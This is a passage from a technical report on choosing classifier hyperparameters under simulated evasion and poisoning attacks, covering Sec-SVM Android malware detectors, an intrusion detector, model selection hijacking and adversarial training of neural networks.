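Sec-SVM also has the practical drawback of using almost all the features. An ordinary SVM gives many features a weight of zero or nearly zero, so a designer could drop them.

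### Choosing the bounds

Demontis and colleagues tried all nine pairs of an upper bound of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and a lower bound of −1, −0.5 or −0.1. They used the same two bounds for all 10,000 features and ran the validation loop on 30,000 training apps, with five folds and C = 1. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge and could add any feature and remove features that came from the code. They chose the pair with the largest A + 0.01·S, where A was the detection rate at 1% false positives and S was the average of that rate over attack budgets from 1 upwards. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random selections of apps.

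They set λ to only 0.01 to avoid losing more clean detection than necessary. At the proportions in their data, the 30,000 training apps would include about 1,330 malicious ones. If a classifier with one pair of bounds detects five more of these than a classifier with another pair, its A is about 0.004 higher, and the other classifier needs an S about 0.38 higher to compensate. With λ this small, chance differences in clean detection could easily outweigh a large difference in security.

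Demontis and colleagues fixed C at 1 for all the classifiers, partly to make the comparison fair. In preliminary experiments, changing C had made no significant difference to accuracy, except that high values caused overfitting. But C also affects the size of the weights, so classifiers trained with different values of C might be equally accurate but perform differently under attack. The experiment doesn't show whether a different C would have made the ordinary SVM more secure.

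The tuning led to bounds that allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, and the largest absolute weight in the trained classifiers averaged 0.5. Of the nine pairs, an upper bound of 0.5 and a lower bound of −0.1 fit these two facts best.

### Results in 2017

In each of the ten runs, Demontis and colleagues randomly drew 60,000 apps from their 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious ones. They used half for training and gave the other half to the simulated attacker, who needed data for the mimicry and limited-knowledge attacks. They tested on the remaining apps, about 67,000.

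They compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary SVM and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the training apps and half of the features. Averaging also spreads the weights more evenly, though less than Sec-SVM's bounds do. Without an attack, the averaged SVMs did best and caught more than 96% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were only slightly worse.

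Under the perfect-knowledge attack, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, and Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, but the ratio of fifteen to two is 7.5, and the ratio could be different at another detection rate.

Sec-SVM also declined more slowly than the other classifiers under the limited-knowledge attack. Mimicry attacks were less effective, as expected, since the attacker knows less. Even so, Demontis and colleagues list Sec-SVM's performance against attackers with perfect or limited knowledge as a limitation. They suggest retraining the detector often and varying how its training data are collected, to make it harder for attackers to learn enough about the detector.

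Most of the features that the attacks on Sec-SVM removed were common in malware. One, a function call that identifies the phone's network operator, occurred in 46% of the malicious apps. When most weights are about the same size, the attacker has no small group of heavily weighted features to target, so the features changed most often are those that occur in many malicious apps.

For the obfuscation test, Demontis and colleagues used about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections and disguised them with DexGuard in seven ways. The detection rate never fell below 90% at a 1% false-positive rate. Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged SVMs, and the ordinary SVM was usually worse. Renaming an app's own methods had little effect, because Drebin relies mainly on calls to Android's functions, and DexGuard cannot rename those. Encrypting the app's classes hid more of the calls but left the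 manifest mostly intact. Some of the malware was also in the Drebin collection, so the test was not fully independent.

They also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, because the simulated attacker could not remove any of them. This version detected significantly less malware when there was no attack.

All the splits were random, so the experiment does not measure how Sec-SVM copes with malware newer than its training data.

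### What the tuning contributed

The comparison between two and fifteen changes shows the effect of replacing an ordinary SVM with a tuned, bounded one, but not how much of the improvement came from simulating attacks during validation. All nine candidates had bounds, so choosing any of them would have produced some form of Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues don't report a comparison with choosing among the same nine pairs by clean detection alone.

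Such a comparison would need three classifiers: the ordinary SVM, the Sec-SVM with the highest A, and the Sec-SVM with the highest A + λS. Suppose their detection rates fell to 60% after 2, 13 and 15 changes respectively. The bounds would account for 11 of the 13 extra changes, and tuning for A + λS would account for the other two. If the numbers of changes were instead 2, 4 and 15, the tuning would account for 11. The published results are consistent with either case.

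They are also consistent with the simulated attacks having had no effect on the choice. With λ at 0.01, the pair with the highest clean detection may well have had the highest total too. Clean validation might have led to the same bounds, although Demontis and colleagues attribute the larger positive weights to their tuning procedure.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for bounding the weights against attackers who change a limited number of features. It also shows that choosing hyperparameters by A + λS is practical and can produce a classifier that loses little accuracy on clean data, but not that this procedure finds a more secure setting than ordinary cross-validation would.

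### Attacks with working apps

Demontis and colleagues altered lists of features rather than the apps themselves. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM with modified apps that they installed and started on an Android emulator. To make them, they:

1. Looked for the features with the most benign weights in the classifier.
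2. Found benign apps that contained these features and cut out the relevant code, together with everything it needed to work.
3. Ranked the pieces of code by how far each would lower the score of a particular malicious app.
4. Added pieces to the list until the score was low enough, leaving out any that would add a dangerous permission or more than one new permission.
5. Inserted the chosen pieces into the malware behind conditions that are always false but look uncertain to analysis software.

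The inserted code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. Software that deletes unreachable code would have trouble recognising it, because the conditions hide that it is unreachable.

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, about 10% of them malicious. To choose Sec-SVM's largest permitted weight, they limited the loss in performance on clean data to a 2% fall in the area under the ROC curve, which gave a bound of 0.25.

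This limit allowed a much larger loss in detection. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%, while Sec-SVM caught only 4,108, or 69%. Each classifier used its own threshold of zero, so part of the gap may be due to different false-positive rates. Still, a designer who will run a detector at one threshold should set the limit on the detection rate at that threshold, not on the area under the whole curve.

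Every malicious app that Pierazzi and colleagues built evaded the classifier it targeted, whether that was the ordinary SVM or Sec-SVM. This result excludes apps for which the code-transplanting software failed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features. But one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it, so adding more features does not necessarily take more work. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar in size and other statistics to those that evaded the ordinary SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the 2017 evaluation overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness because it measures the attacker's effort by the number of changed features.

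The attacker in this experiment had perfect knowledge and could add as many features as necessary, which a linear classifier can hardly withstand. The attacker collected code for the 500 most benign features. If each had a weight of −0.25, adding them all would lower an app's score by 125, far more than most malware would need to evade detection. Sec-SVM can therefore still be harder to evade at a fixed budget of features, even if this attack succeeds 100% of the time.

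If an attacker can add 50 features with a few pieces of code, an S averaged over budgets of 1 to 15 features describes an attacker who stops unusually early. A designer could instead measure the budget in transplanted pieces of code, and let each piece change all the features it brings. Two pairs of bounds that give clearly different security when the attacker adds single features might then give classifiers that are almost equally easy to evade.

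### Sec-SVM against newer detectors

In 2025, Sotgiu, Pintor, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues ran the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition as part of ELSA, a European project on AI security. Drebin and Sec-SVM served as baselines. The competition tested detectors on malware newer than their training data. The training set contained 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test set for attacks contained 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector could flag no more than 1% of the benign apps.

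In the first track, the simulated attacker altered up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The attacker knew the features and could see the detector's confidence score for any number of altered samples, but did not know how the detector worked internally. In the second track, the attacker altered working apps without knowing the detector or its features.

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe the detector that won the first track and report these results:

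| Detector | False positives | Detection, no attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Working apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

Without an attack, Sec-SVM's detection rate was again only about two percentage points lower than Drebin's, and it again did better than Drebin under every attack. But it missed 85% of the malware after 25 changes, so it is still far from adequate protection.

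With these figures, the choice of classifier depends on λ. Averaged over the three budgets, S is about 0.002 for Drebin and 0.103 for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM has the larger A + λS only if λ is above about 0.19, which corresponds to attackers manipulating about 16% of the malware. With the λ of 0.01 used in 2017, a designer would keep Drebin. Including smaller budgets would probably lower the break-even value, because the 2017 results suggest that Sec-SVM has its largest advantage at those budgets.

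C-PCT is a neural network trained on successive batches of data in a way that preserves the earlier network's correct predictions. It did worse than Sec-SVM when the attacker altered features directly, but three times as well when the attacker altered working apps. A designer's choice between the two would therefore depend on which attack was used to compute S.

DeepTrust uses two neural networks in sequence. If the first gives an app a score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust classifies the app as malware. For lower scores, it uses the second network's result if that network classifies the app as malicious or a separate anomaly detector flags the app as unusual. Otherwise, it uses the first network's score with a threshold of 0.5. An attacker who gets past the first check therefore faces a different classifier and cannot easily tell which network produced the score.

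Both networks had adversarial training, which means that the training data included malware altered to evade them. This training has its own hyperparameters, such as the number of features the simulated attacker may change. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues searched for good values by maximising

J = max(0, (TNR − 0.95)/0.05) · (D₀ · D₂₅ · D₅₀ · D₁₀₀)^(1/4)

Here TNR is the share of benign apps that the detector does not flag, and D₀ to D₁₀₀ are the detection rates on validation malware with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features. This is validation under simulated attack, but with the terms multiplied instead of added. Halving any one of the four detection rates lowers J by 16%, whatever its value. If the detector catches nothing at one budget, J is zero, so a high detection rate on unmodified malware cannot make up for a complete failure under attack. With the competition results from the table,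 J would be 0 for Drebin, 0.15 for Sec-SVM and 0.31 for DeepTrust.

The first factor falls from 1 to 0 as the false-positive rate rises from 0% to 5%. It doesn't enforce the competition's 1% limit, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adjusted the final thresholds by hand to meet it. They compared training settings and arrangements of the networks, but not rules for choosing the settings. As with Sec-SVM, the results therefore don't separate the effect of the tuning from that of the model.

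DeepTrust's lead may be partly due to the competition's conditions. DeepTrust flagged more than twice as many benign apps as Drebin or Sec-SVM, and those two would have caught more malware with looser thresholds. The competition also used the same standard attack on every entry. An attacker who designed a search for DeepTrust's sequence of networks might do better.

An ordinary neural network with no defence did as well as Sec-SVM in the first track. It caught 15.3% of the malware after 25 changes and 5.2% after 100, with 0.38% false positives. Either bounded weights offer no advantage over such a network, or the attack is worse at finding weaknesses in a neural network than in a linear classifier. The second explanation is worth testing because neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment seemed secure until the attack improved.

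The third track measured how well detectors kept working on newer apps without simulated attacks. The score was the area under the F1 curve across four test sets from 2020 to 2022. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. Drebin came first with 0.793, followed by DeepTrust with 0.782 and Sec-SVM with 0.771. Resistance to simulated attacks therefore did not improve performance as malware changed.

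### Adversarial training and attacks in 2026

Adversarial training has produced some of the best recent results, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that the method's effect on real malware detection remains poorly understood. They say earlier studies often examined separately factors such as the realism of the altered samples.

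In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on seven Android detectors, including Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM. Their program learns by trial and error on a substitute detector which pieces of benign code to insert and when to submit the altered app to the real one. The real detector returns only a label, malicious or benign, without a confidence score. The attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across the seven detectors. Attackers can therefore evade current detectors most of the time with far less than perfect knowledge, which weakens the argument that the perfect-knowledge attack in S is too pessimistic.

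McFadden and colleagues also used a perfect-knowledge version of their program for adversarial training. This reduced the success rates of both their own attack and an older one, based on the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, to below 17%. A detector trained against the older attack instead was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. A designer who used the older attack to estimate S would probably have thought this detector much safer than it was.

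The protection also weakened when the attacker obtained pieces of code that the defender had not used in training. A designer can check for this problem by keeping some code out of training and giving it to the simulated attacker during validation.

*Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) reports that the F1 scores of two linear detectors and a combination of them fell by 68–84% when an attacker could change every feature by up to 0.10. This result is weak evidence about Sec-SVM because the type of change matters. Sec-SVM bounds its largest weight to defend against large changes to a few features, and a real attacker can't change a permission by 0.10 because an app either has the permission or lacks it.

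When McFadden and colleagues updated adversarially trained detectors with newly labelled apps, the detectors regained the accuracy they had lost as malware changed but became easier to evade. An updating method that also took attacks into account preserved both accuracy and resistance to evasion. A designer who retrains a detector on new apps therefore needs to estimate S again, even if the hyperparameters stay the same.

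## When the attacker can alter the training or validation data

An evasion attack does not change the training data, so the designer can train each candidate classifier once and then attack it. An attacker who can add samples to the training data changes the classifier. An attacker who can alter the validation data can influence which hyperparameters the designer chooses, even if every candidate was trained on clean data.

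### Simulating a poisoning attack

To simulate poisoning, the designer adds the attack samples to the training folds. The validation fold stays clean because it represents the inputs that the deployed classifier will have to judge. The attack budget is now the share of the training data that the attacker injects:

```
divide the data into K folds

for each candidate setting h:
    for each fold k:
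        for each injected share p, starting with 0:
            copy the other K − 1 folds
            add attack samples until they make up a share p of the copy
            train classifier f with setting h on the copy
            score f on the untouched fold k      → result[h, k, p]
    average result[h, k, 0] over the folds       → A for setting h
    average result[h, k, p] over the folds, for each p above 0
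```

The designer can average the results for the shares above zero to get S, or combine them in one of the other ways described earlier.

The designer has to split the data before adding the attack samples. Otherwise some attack samples end up in the validation folds, and a candidate classifier that has learned what the attacker wanted scores higher for it.

Poisoning takes far more computation to simulate than evasion, because the designer has to retrain every candidate at every budget. With 9 candidates, 5 folds and 20 budgets, that means 900 training runs in addition to the 45 on clean data. If the attacker tailors the poisoning samples to the classifier, the designer also has to compute a separate set for each candidate.

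Unlike evasion, poisoning can change the scores of benign samples, so a designer who measures the detection rate at 1% false positives has to reset the threshold after each round of training, using the benign samples in the clean fold. This assumes that the operators of the deployed system will also have clean benign samples for setting its threshold.

### Kernel width in an intrusion detector

Biggio and colleagues simulated poisoning in their intrusion-detection example. The detector is a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, which learns only from normal traffic. Its operators regularly retrain it on recent, unlabelled traffic. They may first remove known intrusions with a signature-based filter, but they assume the rest is normal, so an attacker can add samples to the training data.

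The detector describes each packet by 256 features, one for the frequency of each byte value in the packet's content. The hyperparameter ν limits the share of training samples that fall outside the region the SVM treats as normal. Biggio and colleagues fixed ν at 0.01 and compared two values, 0.5 and 0.01, for the only other hyperparameter, the kernel parameter γ.

The simulated attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the trained parameters. The attacker first sends packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusions planned for later. These packets can be harmless, so a signature-based filter may let them through. Biggio and colleagues simulated the packets, rather than building them, by copying the feature values of the 205 intrusions in the test set. They added copies to the 20,000 legitimate training packets until the copies made up half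 of the training set, with about 98 copies of each intrusion. They stopped there because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data.

Without an attack, γ = 0.5 gave a slightly larger area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, so ordinary validation would have favoured it. But its performance dropped sharply as the injected share rose, and fell below that of γ = 0.01 at a share of about 1%. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the share exceeded 30%, and then declined only slightly. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could not inject more than 1%.

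In this example, an injected share of 1% is about 200 packets. The web server received about 1.7 million legitimate packets in five days, so at the average rate it would collect 20,000 in less than an hour and a half. An attacker could easily send 200 more in that time.

### Why the narrow kernel fails

With an RBF kernel, a training packet's influence on the score fades with distance as exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). Suppose an attacker injects a packet at a squared distance of 20 from the nearest legitimate ones. With γ = 0.5, the influence of each legitimate packet at that point is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, while the injected packet's influence is 1. The score there depends almost entirely on the injected packet and forms a separate peak, so a later intrusion with the same features looks normal.

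With γ = 0.01, the nearest legitimate packets have an influence of e⁻⁰·², or about 0.82, at the same point. The injected packet no longer stands out, and the scores form a single broad peak around most of the legitimate traffic. The intrusion scores lower than most normal packets, so a suitable threshold can still separate them.

The wider kernel helps only if the operators set that threshold on traffic they trust to be clean. Suppose the attacker injects 2,222 samples, or 10% of the enlarged training set of 22,222. With ν = 0.01, the SVM can leave at most 222 training samples outside the normal region, so at least 2,000 of the injected ones, or 90%, must lie inside it. At the SVM's own threshold, roughly the same share of the matching intrusions would get through, whatever the value of γ. The area under the ROC curve does not show this because it covers many thresholds.

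The injected samples in the simulation also have exactly the same features as the later intrusions, which is a strong assumption. If the attacker changed plans and the intrusions had somewhat different byte frequencies, the intrusions might fall outside the narrow peaks that γ = 0.5 creates. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the weakness of γ = 0.5 more than that of γ = 0.01. A designer could check this by copying half of the known intrusions into the training data and testing on the other half.

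### Tuning as a two-level problem

The attacker in this example injected the same samples whatever the value of γ. A more capable attacker would compute them for the particular training procedure, including the way the designer chooses the hyperparameters. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

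min over h, max over P of L(V, w\*)

where w\* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, h, w)

The second line is ordinary training, in which the learning algorithm takes the hyperparameters h and finds the weights w\* with the smallest loss on the clean data D and the poisoned samples P together. The first line measures the resulting classifier's loss on a validation set V. The designer chooses h to minimize this loss, while the attacker chooses P to maximize it. Both choices affect the validation loss only through the trained weights w\*.

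Trying every combination would take far too long, because P contains every feature of every poisoned sample. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead estimate how a small change in P or h would affect the validation loss after training. They then repeatedly adjust P to raise the loss and h to lower it. This search may miss the strongest attack, so the true worst case could be worse than the one it finds.

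The hyperparameter they tune is the strength of regularisation in logistic regression. Training minimises

loss on the training data + (e^ρ / 2) · (w₁² + … + w_d²)

This report writes the exponent as ρ instead of the original λ to avoid confusion with the trade-off parameter. A larger ρ, much like a smaller C in the SVM, keeps the weights small, so that a few training samples cannot move the boundary far. In a demonstration with 32 training points, a single poisoned point moved the boundary considerably without regularisation, but only slightly with ρ ≈ 3. The best value of ρ also depended on the poisoned point's position, and was highest where that point could do the most damage.

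Earlier studies of poisoning had kept the regularisation strength fixed. In 2015, for example, Xiao and colleagues found that an attacker could greatly increase the error of regularised linear classifiers, but they used the same strength however many samples the attacker injected. A designer with a clean validation set would notice the higher error and choose stronger regularisation. Testing attacks only at the strength tuned on clean data therefore overstates the damage if the designer retunes, though it is more accurate if the designer never does.

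### Experiments with regularisation strength

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on pairs of image classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 8. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the work in a larger study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Logistic regression | Logistic regression and neural networks with two hidden layers |
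| Penalty | Squared weights | Squared or absolute weights |
| Training samples | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted validation samples | 171 | 500 or 1,000 |
| Largest poisoned share | 16.6% | 35% |
| Repetitions | 10 | 10 |

In both studies the poisoned samples replaced clean ones, so the training set stayed the same size. The attacker knew everything about the system and could read the validation set but not change it.

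For logistic regression, both studies compared four ways of setting the regularisation strength: little or no regularisation, a very large fixed value, the value that 5-fold cross-validation selected on clean data, and a value learned on the trusted validation set during the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues computed a separate attack for each of the four.

The attack raised the error sharply when the classifier used little or no regularisation, or the regularisation value from clean cross-validation. The very large value limited the damage but made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack. With the learned value, the classifier performed about as well without poisoning as one with little regularisation or the value from clean cross-validation. Under heavy poisoning, it performed about as well as one with the very large value.

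The learned regularisation strength increased with the number of poisoned samples, although in the larger study it eventually levelled off. Penalising the absolute values of the weights protected the classifier about as well as penalising their squares. In the neural networks, the attack affected the later layers more, and using a different regularisation strength for each layer could help.

These results don't transfer directly to spam or malware. The images came from balanced pairs of classes, and the attacker wanted to raise the overall error. An attacker who wants only one kind of malware to get through may barely change the loss on a general validation set, so retuning would not adjust the hyperparameters to counter the attack.

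The designer also needs validation samples that the attacker has not altered. Cross-validation on a poisoned collection doesn't provide them, because the attack samples end up in both the training and the validation folds. Suppose an attacker has planted false labels on 20% of the samples. One candidate classifies 95% of the clean samples correctly and matches 10% of the false labels, so its cross-validated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. Another classifies 85% of the clean samples correctly but matches 80% of the false labels, so its cross-validated accuracy is 84%. Cross-validation would select the second candidate, although it is ten percentage points worse on clean data.

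### Attacks on the selection step

If an attacker can change the validation set, the designer may choose a bad setting even when the training data are clean. Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) call this model selection hijacking in *Moshi Moshi?*. The attacker replaces some or all of the validation samples with artificial ones, so that the attacker's preferred candidate has the lowest validation loss. The designer's code and selection rule stay the same, and the designer trained the chosen model properly.

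This attacker must be able to read and alter the validation set, and must know the training data and the list of candidate models. The attacker also has the trained models in the stronger version of the attack, but has to train substitutes in the weaker version. Petrucci and colleagues suggest this could happen with public datasets that come already split into training, validation and test sets, because many developers use those splits unchanged. A company that trains models for customers could also supply an altered validation set to steer those customers towards models that cost more to run.

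The experiments covered three classification tasks, with 180 candidate models for handwritten digits (MNIST), 42 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and 16 for spoken commands. The attacker tried to get the designer to choose a model that had a higher loss on ordinary data, ran more slowly or used more energy. The number of active neurons in each network also served as a rough substitute for energy use.

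Petrucci and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.42%, but they count even the smallest increase in the attacker's measure as a success. The attack on accuracy was the most reliable, succeeding in 81 of 82 tests on the full lists of candidates and on smaller groups from them. Attackers with substitute models did about as well as those with the real ones.

The size of the effect varied much more. The table shows the ratio between the model chosen after the attack and the one chosen without it. In these tests, the attacker replaced the whole validation set and the designer chose from the full list. Where two figures appear, the first is for an attacker with the trained models and the second is for one with substitutes.

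| Attacker's aim | Digits | Photographs | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 21.27 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 4.14 / 2.32 |
| Slower model | 3.82 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 |
| More energy | 1.24 | 1.01 | Not tested |
| More active neurons | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

Petrucci and colleagues report that the attack increased processing time by 83.33% on average. Almost all of this increase comes from the digits, where the chosen model took nearly four times as long. For the photographs and spoken commands, the attack produced no meaningful slowdown and sometimes led to a faster model. The results are good evidence that an attacker can make the designer choose a less accurate model, but only weak evidence that an attacker can make the model slower or increase its energy use.

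The attacker may not need to replace the whole validation set. Petrucci and colleagues also tried replacing 10% to 80% of it, and found no clear advantage in replacing all of it. The results for spoken commands were erratic.

*Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, April 2026) is a shorter account of the same experiments as the 2025 version, so it does not independently confirm the results. Its abstract describes an attacker without access to the training data, the models or the system's configuration. In the 2025 version, however, the attacker has the training data in every experiment, and even the weaker attacker knows which kinds of model the designer will compare.

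Neither version tests a defence. The artificial samples do not look much like real ones, so Petrucci and colleagues suggest that a filter for unusual inputs might catch them, but they expect future attacks to produce more convincing samples. Both versions also use a single hold-out set, and Pajola and colleagues leave cross-validation for future work. A designer who receives data already split could combine the training and validation sets and split them again at random. If the attacker has altered 100 of 1,000 validation samples and none of 9,000 training samples, this reduces the altered share of each validation fold from 10% to about 1%. However, some altered samples then enter the training data.

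An attacker could also try to get an easily evaded detector selected, though these experiments did not include a choice between secure and insecure classifiers. The invented malware detectors P and Q from earlier show how little tampering this might take. With λ = 0.1, the more secure detector Q scores 1.014 and P scores 0.999, so Q is selected. Suppose an attacker replaces 2% of the malicious validation samples with ones that P catches and Q misses. On average, this raises P's clean detection rate by about 0.001 and lowers Q's by about 0.019. P would then score higher than Q even if their security scores stayed the same.

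### Keeping a trusted validation set

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think a designer can realistically have a small clean dataset, because an organisation can often verify a few of its data sources. For a spam filter, these might be the mailboxes of employees who agree to check every label. For a malware detector, the designer could use programs directly from their developers and malware that analysts have examined by hand.

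The designer should store these samples separately from the data the system collects automatically and restrict who can change them. A cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, lets the designer detect later changes but not samples that an attacker had already planted, so somebody still has to check where the data came from.

The validation set has to be large enough for the measure the designer uses. With 500 benign samples, a threshold at 1% false positives depends on only five of them. With 200 malicious samples and a true detection rate of 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is about two percentage points, which may be more than the difference between two good candidates.

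A larger trusted validation set can increase the error under attack if the attacker can read it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the set's size on three image tasks in the 2023 study. For classifiers without regularisation, a larger set made the attack more damaging on two of the tasks, because the poisoned samples were less specific to the validation set and did more harm to new data. When the designer learned the regularisation strength, a smaller set gave a lower error on two tasks and a higher error on the third. Keeping the trusted samples secret would remove this advantage for the attacker, but the designer shouldn't count on them staying secret.

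The trusted set should also contain the kinds of malicious samples that matter. If the trusted set for the intrusion detector contained only normal traffic, the designer could measure how many false alarms each value of γ causes, but could not see that γ = 0.5 had begun to let intrusions through.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advise organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly. When the designer retunes after each round of data collection, the results on the trusted set already reflect any poisoning that lowers performance there. The designer doesn't need λ to account for that poisoning, but still needs S and λ to prepare for evasion or for heavier poisoning in future.

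### Choosing settings without trusted data

A designer without trusted samples can still prepare for poisoning by choosing a cautious setting, such as a wider kernel or stronger regularisation. Simulated poisoning can help compare these settings, but if the collected data already contain attack samples, the estimates of both A and S may be wrong. Too much caution can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack, as it did in the experiments with a very large fixed regularisation strength.

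Data from before the system went into use may be safer, because attackers had less reason to tamper with them. The designer can validate on these older samples, but they won't reflect recent changes in spam or malware. The designer can also remove unusual samples before training and validation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that such filters have worked against attackers who did not account for them, but that other researchers have designed poisoned samples to get past them. They also cite results suggesting that stronger regularisation can sometimes make these filters less effective, so the designer should test the filter and the regularisation strength together.

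If the data come from several independent sources, the designer can cap each source's share of the training data. With a cap of 1%, an attacker who controls one source can inject at most 1% of the data. For validation, the designer can score each candidate separately on each source and use the median. If the attacker controls one of five sources, the median always lies between the lowest and highest scores from the other four. The attacker can still change which of two similar candidates scores higher, but cannot give a high median score to a candidate that does badly on all four of the other sources.

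## Tuning neural networks by their accuracy under attack

The validation loop for evasion also works for neural networks, but a network may take hours or days to train, and its security depends on settings that a linear classifier doesn't have. Most research on these settings uses images. The attacker makes the network misclassify an image by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers usually measure security by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A designer can use robust accuracy on validation images as the S in A + λS.

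### The projected-gradient attack

Attacks on images usually limit the size of the change with a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The most common limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ lists the changes to all the pixel values and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them in absolute value. Many experiments use ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other experiments limit the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

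Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It tries to raise the network's loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability:

1. Start from a random δ within the limit.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for each pixel value of the altered image x + δ.
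3. Add a small amount α to each value whose slope is positive, and subtract α from each value whose slope is negative.
4. Move any change larger than ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is time, start again from other random points and keep the altered image with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

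Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the attack starts at 103 and the slope stays positive, the value rises to 105, then 107, and stops at 108 because 109 would exceed the limit. A faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

Like the gradient attacks on malware detectors, PGD can stop at a point that isn't the best. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images, and the final losses were very similar. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better points, but acknowledge that isolated ones may exist.

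### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to train networks. Adversarial training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each training image:

min over w of the average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]

The training algorithm attacks a small batch of images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It repeats this with the next batch, using the new weights. Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% correctly.

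Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. A 10-step attack adds ten gradient computations for each one that adjusts the weights. It also adds hyperparameters and changes the effect of familiar ones:

| Hyperparameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Training budget ε | The largest change the training attack may make |
| Attack steps and step size α | How thoroughly the training attack searches |
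| Weight decay | The penalty on large weights |
| Learning rate | The size of each adjustment to the weights |
| Batch size | The number of images used for each adjustment |
| Stopping epoch | The number of passes through the training data |
| Robustness weight | How much the loss under attack counts relative to the loss on clean images |

The robustness weight appears in methods such as TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. TRADES minimizes the clean loss plus a term that grows when an attack changes the network's output.

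Validation should use the same attack budget for every candidate, even if their training budgets differ. Otherwise, a network trained and tested with ε = 4/255 could appear more secure than one trained and tested with ε = 8/255 only because it faced a weaker attack.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, designers often train for as long as they can, because performance on new data usually keeps improving. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They call this robust overfitting.

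On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after epoch 100 of 200, when the training schedule lowered the learning rate for the first time. The same thing happened on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs:

| Images | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
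| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The loss was smaller for CIFAR-10 attacks limited by the ℓ₂ norm, at 2.7 percentage points. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but didn't prevent the fall, and the peak was lower.

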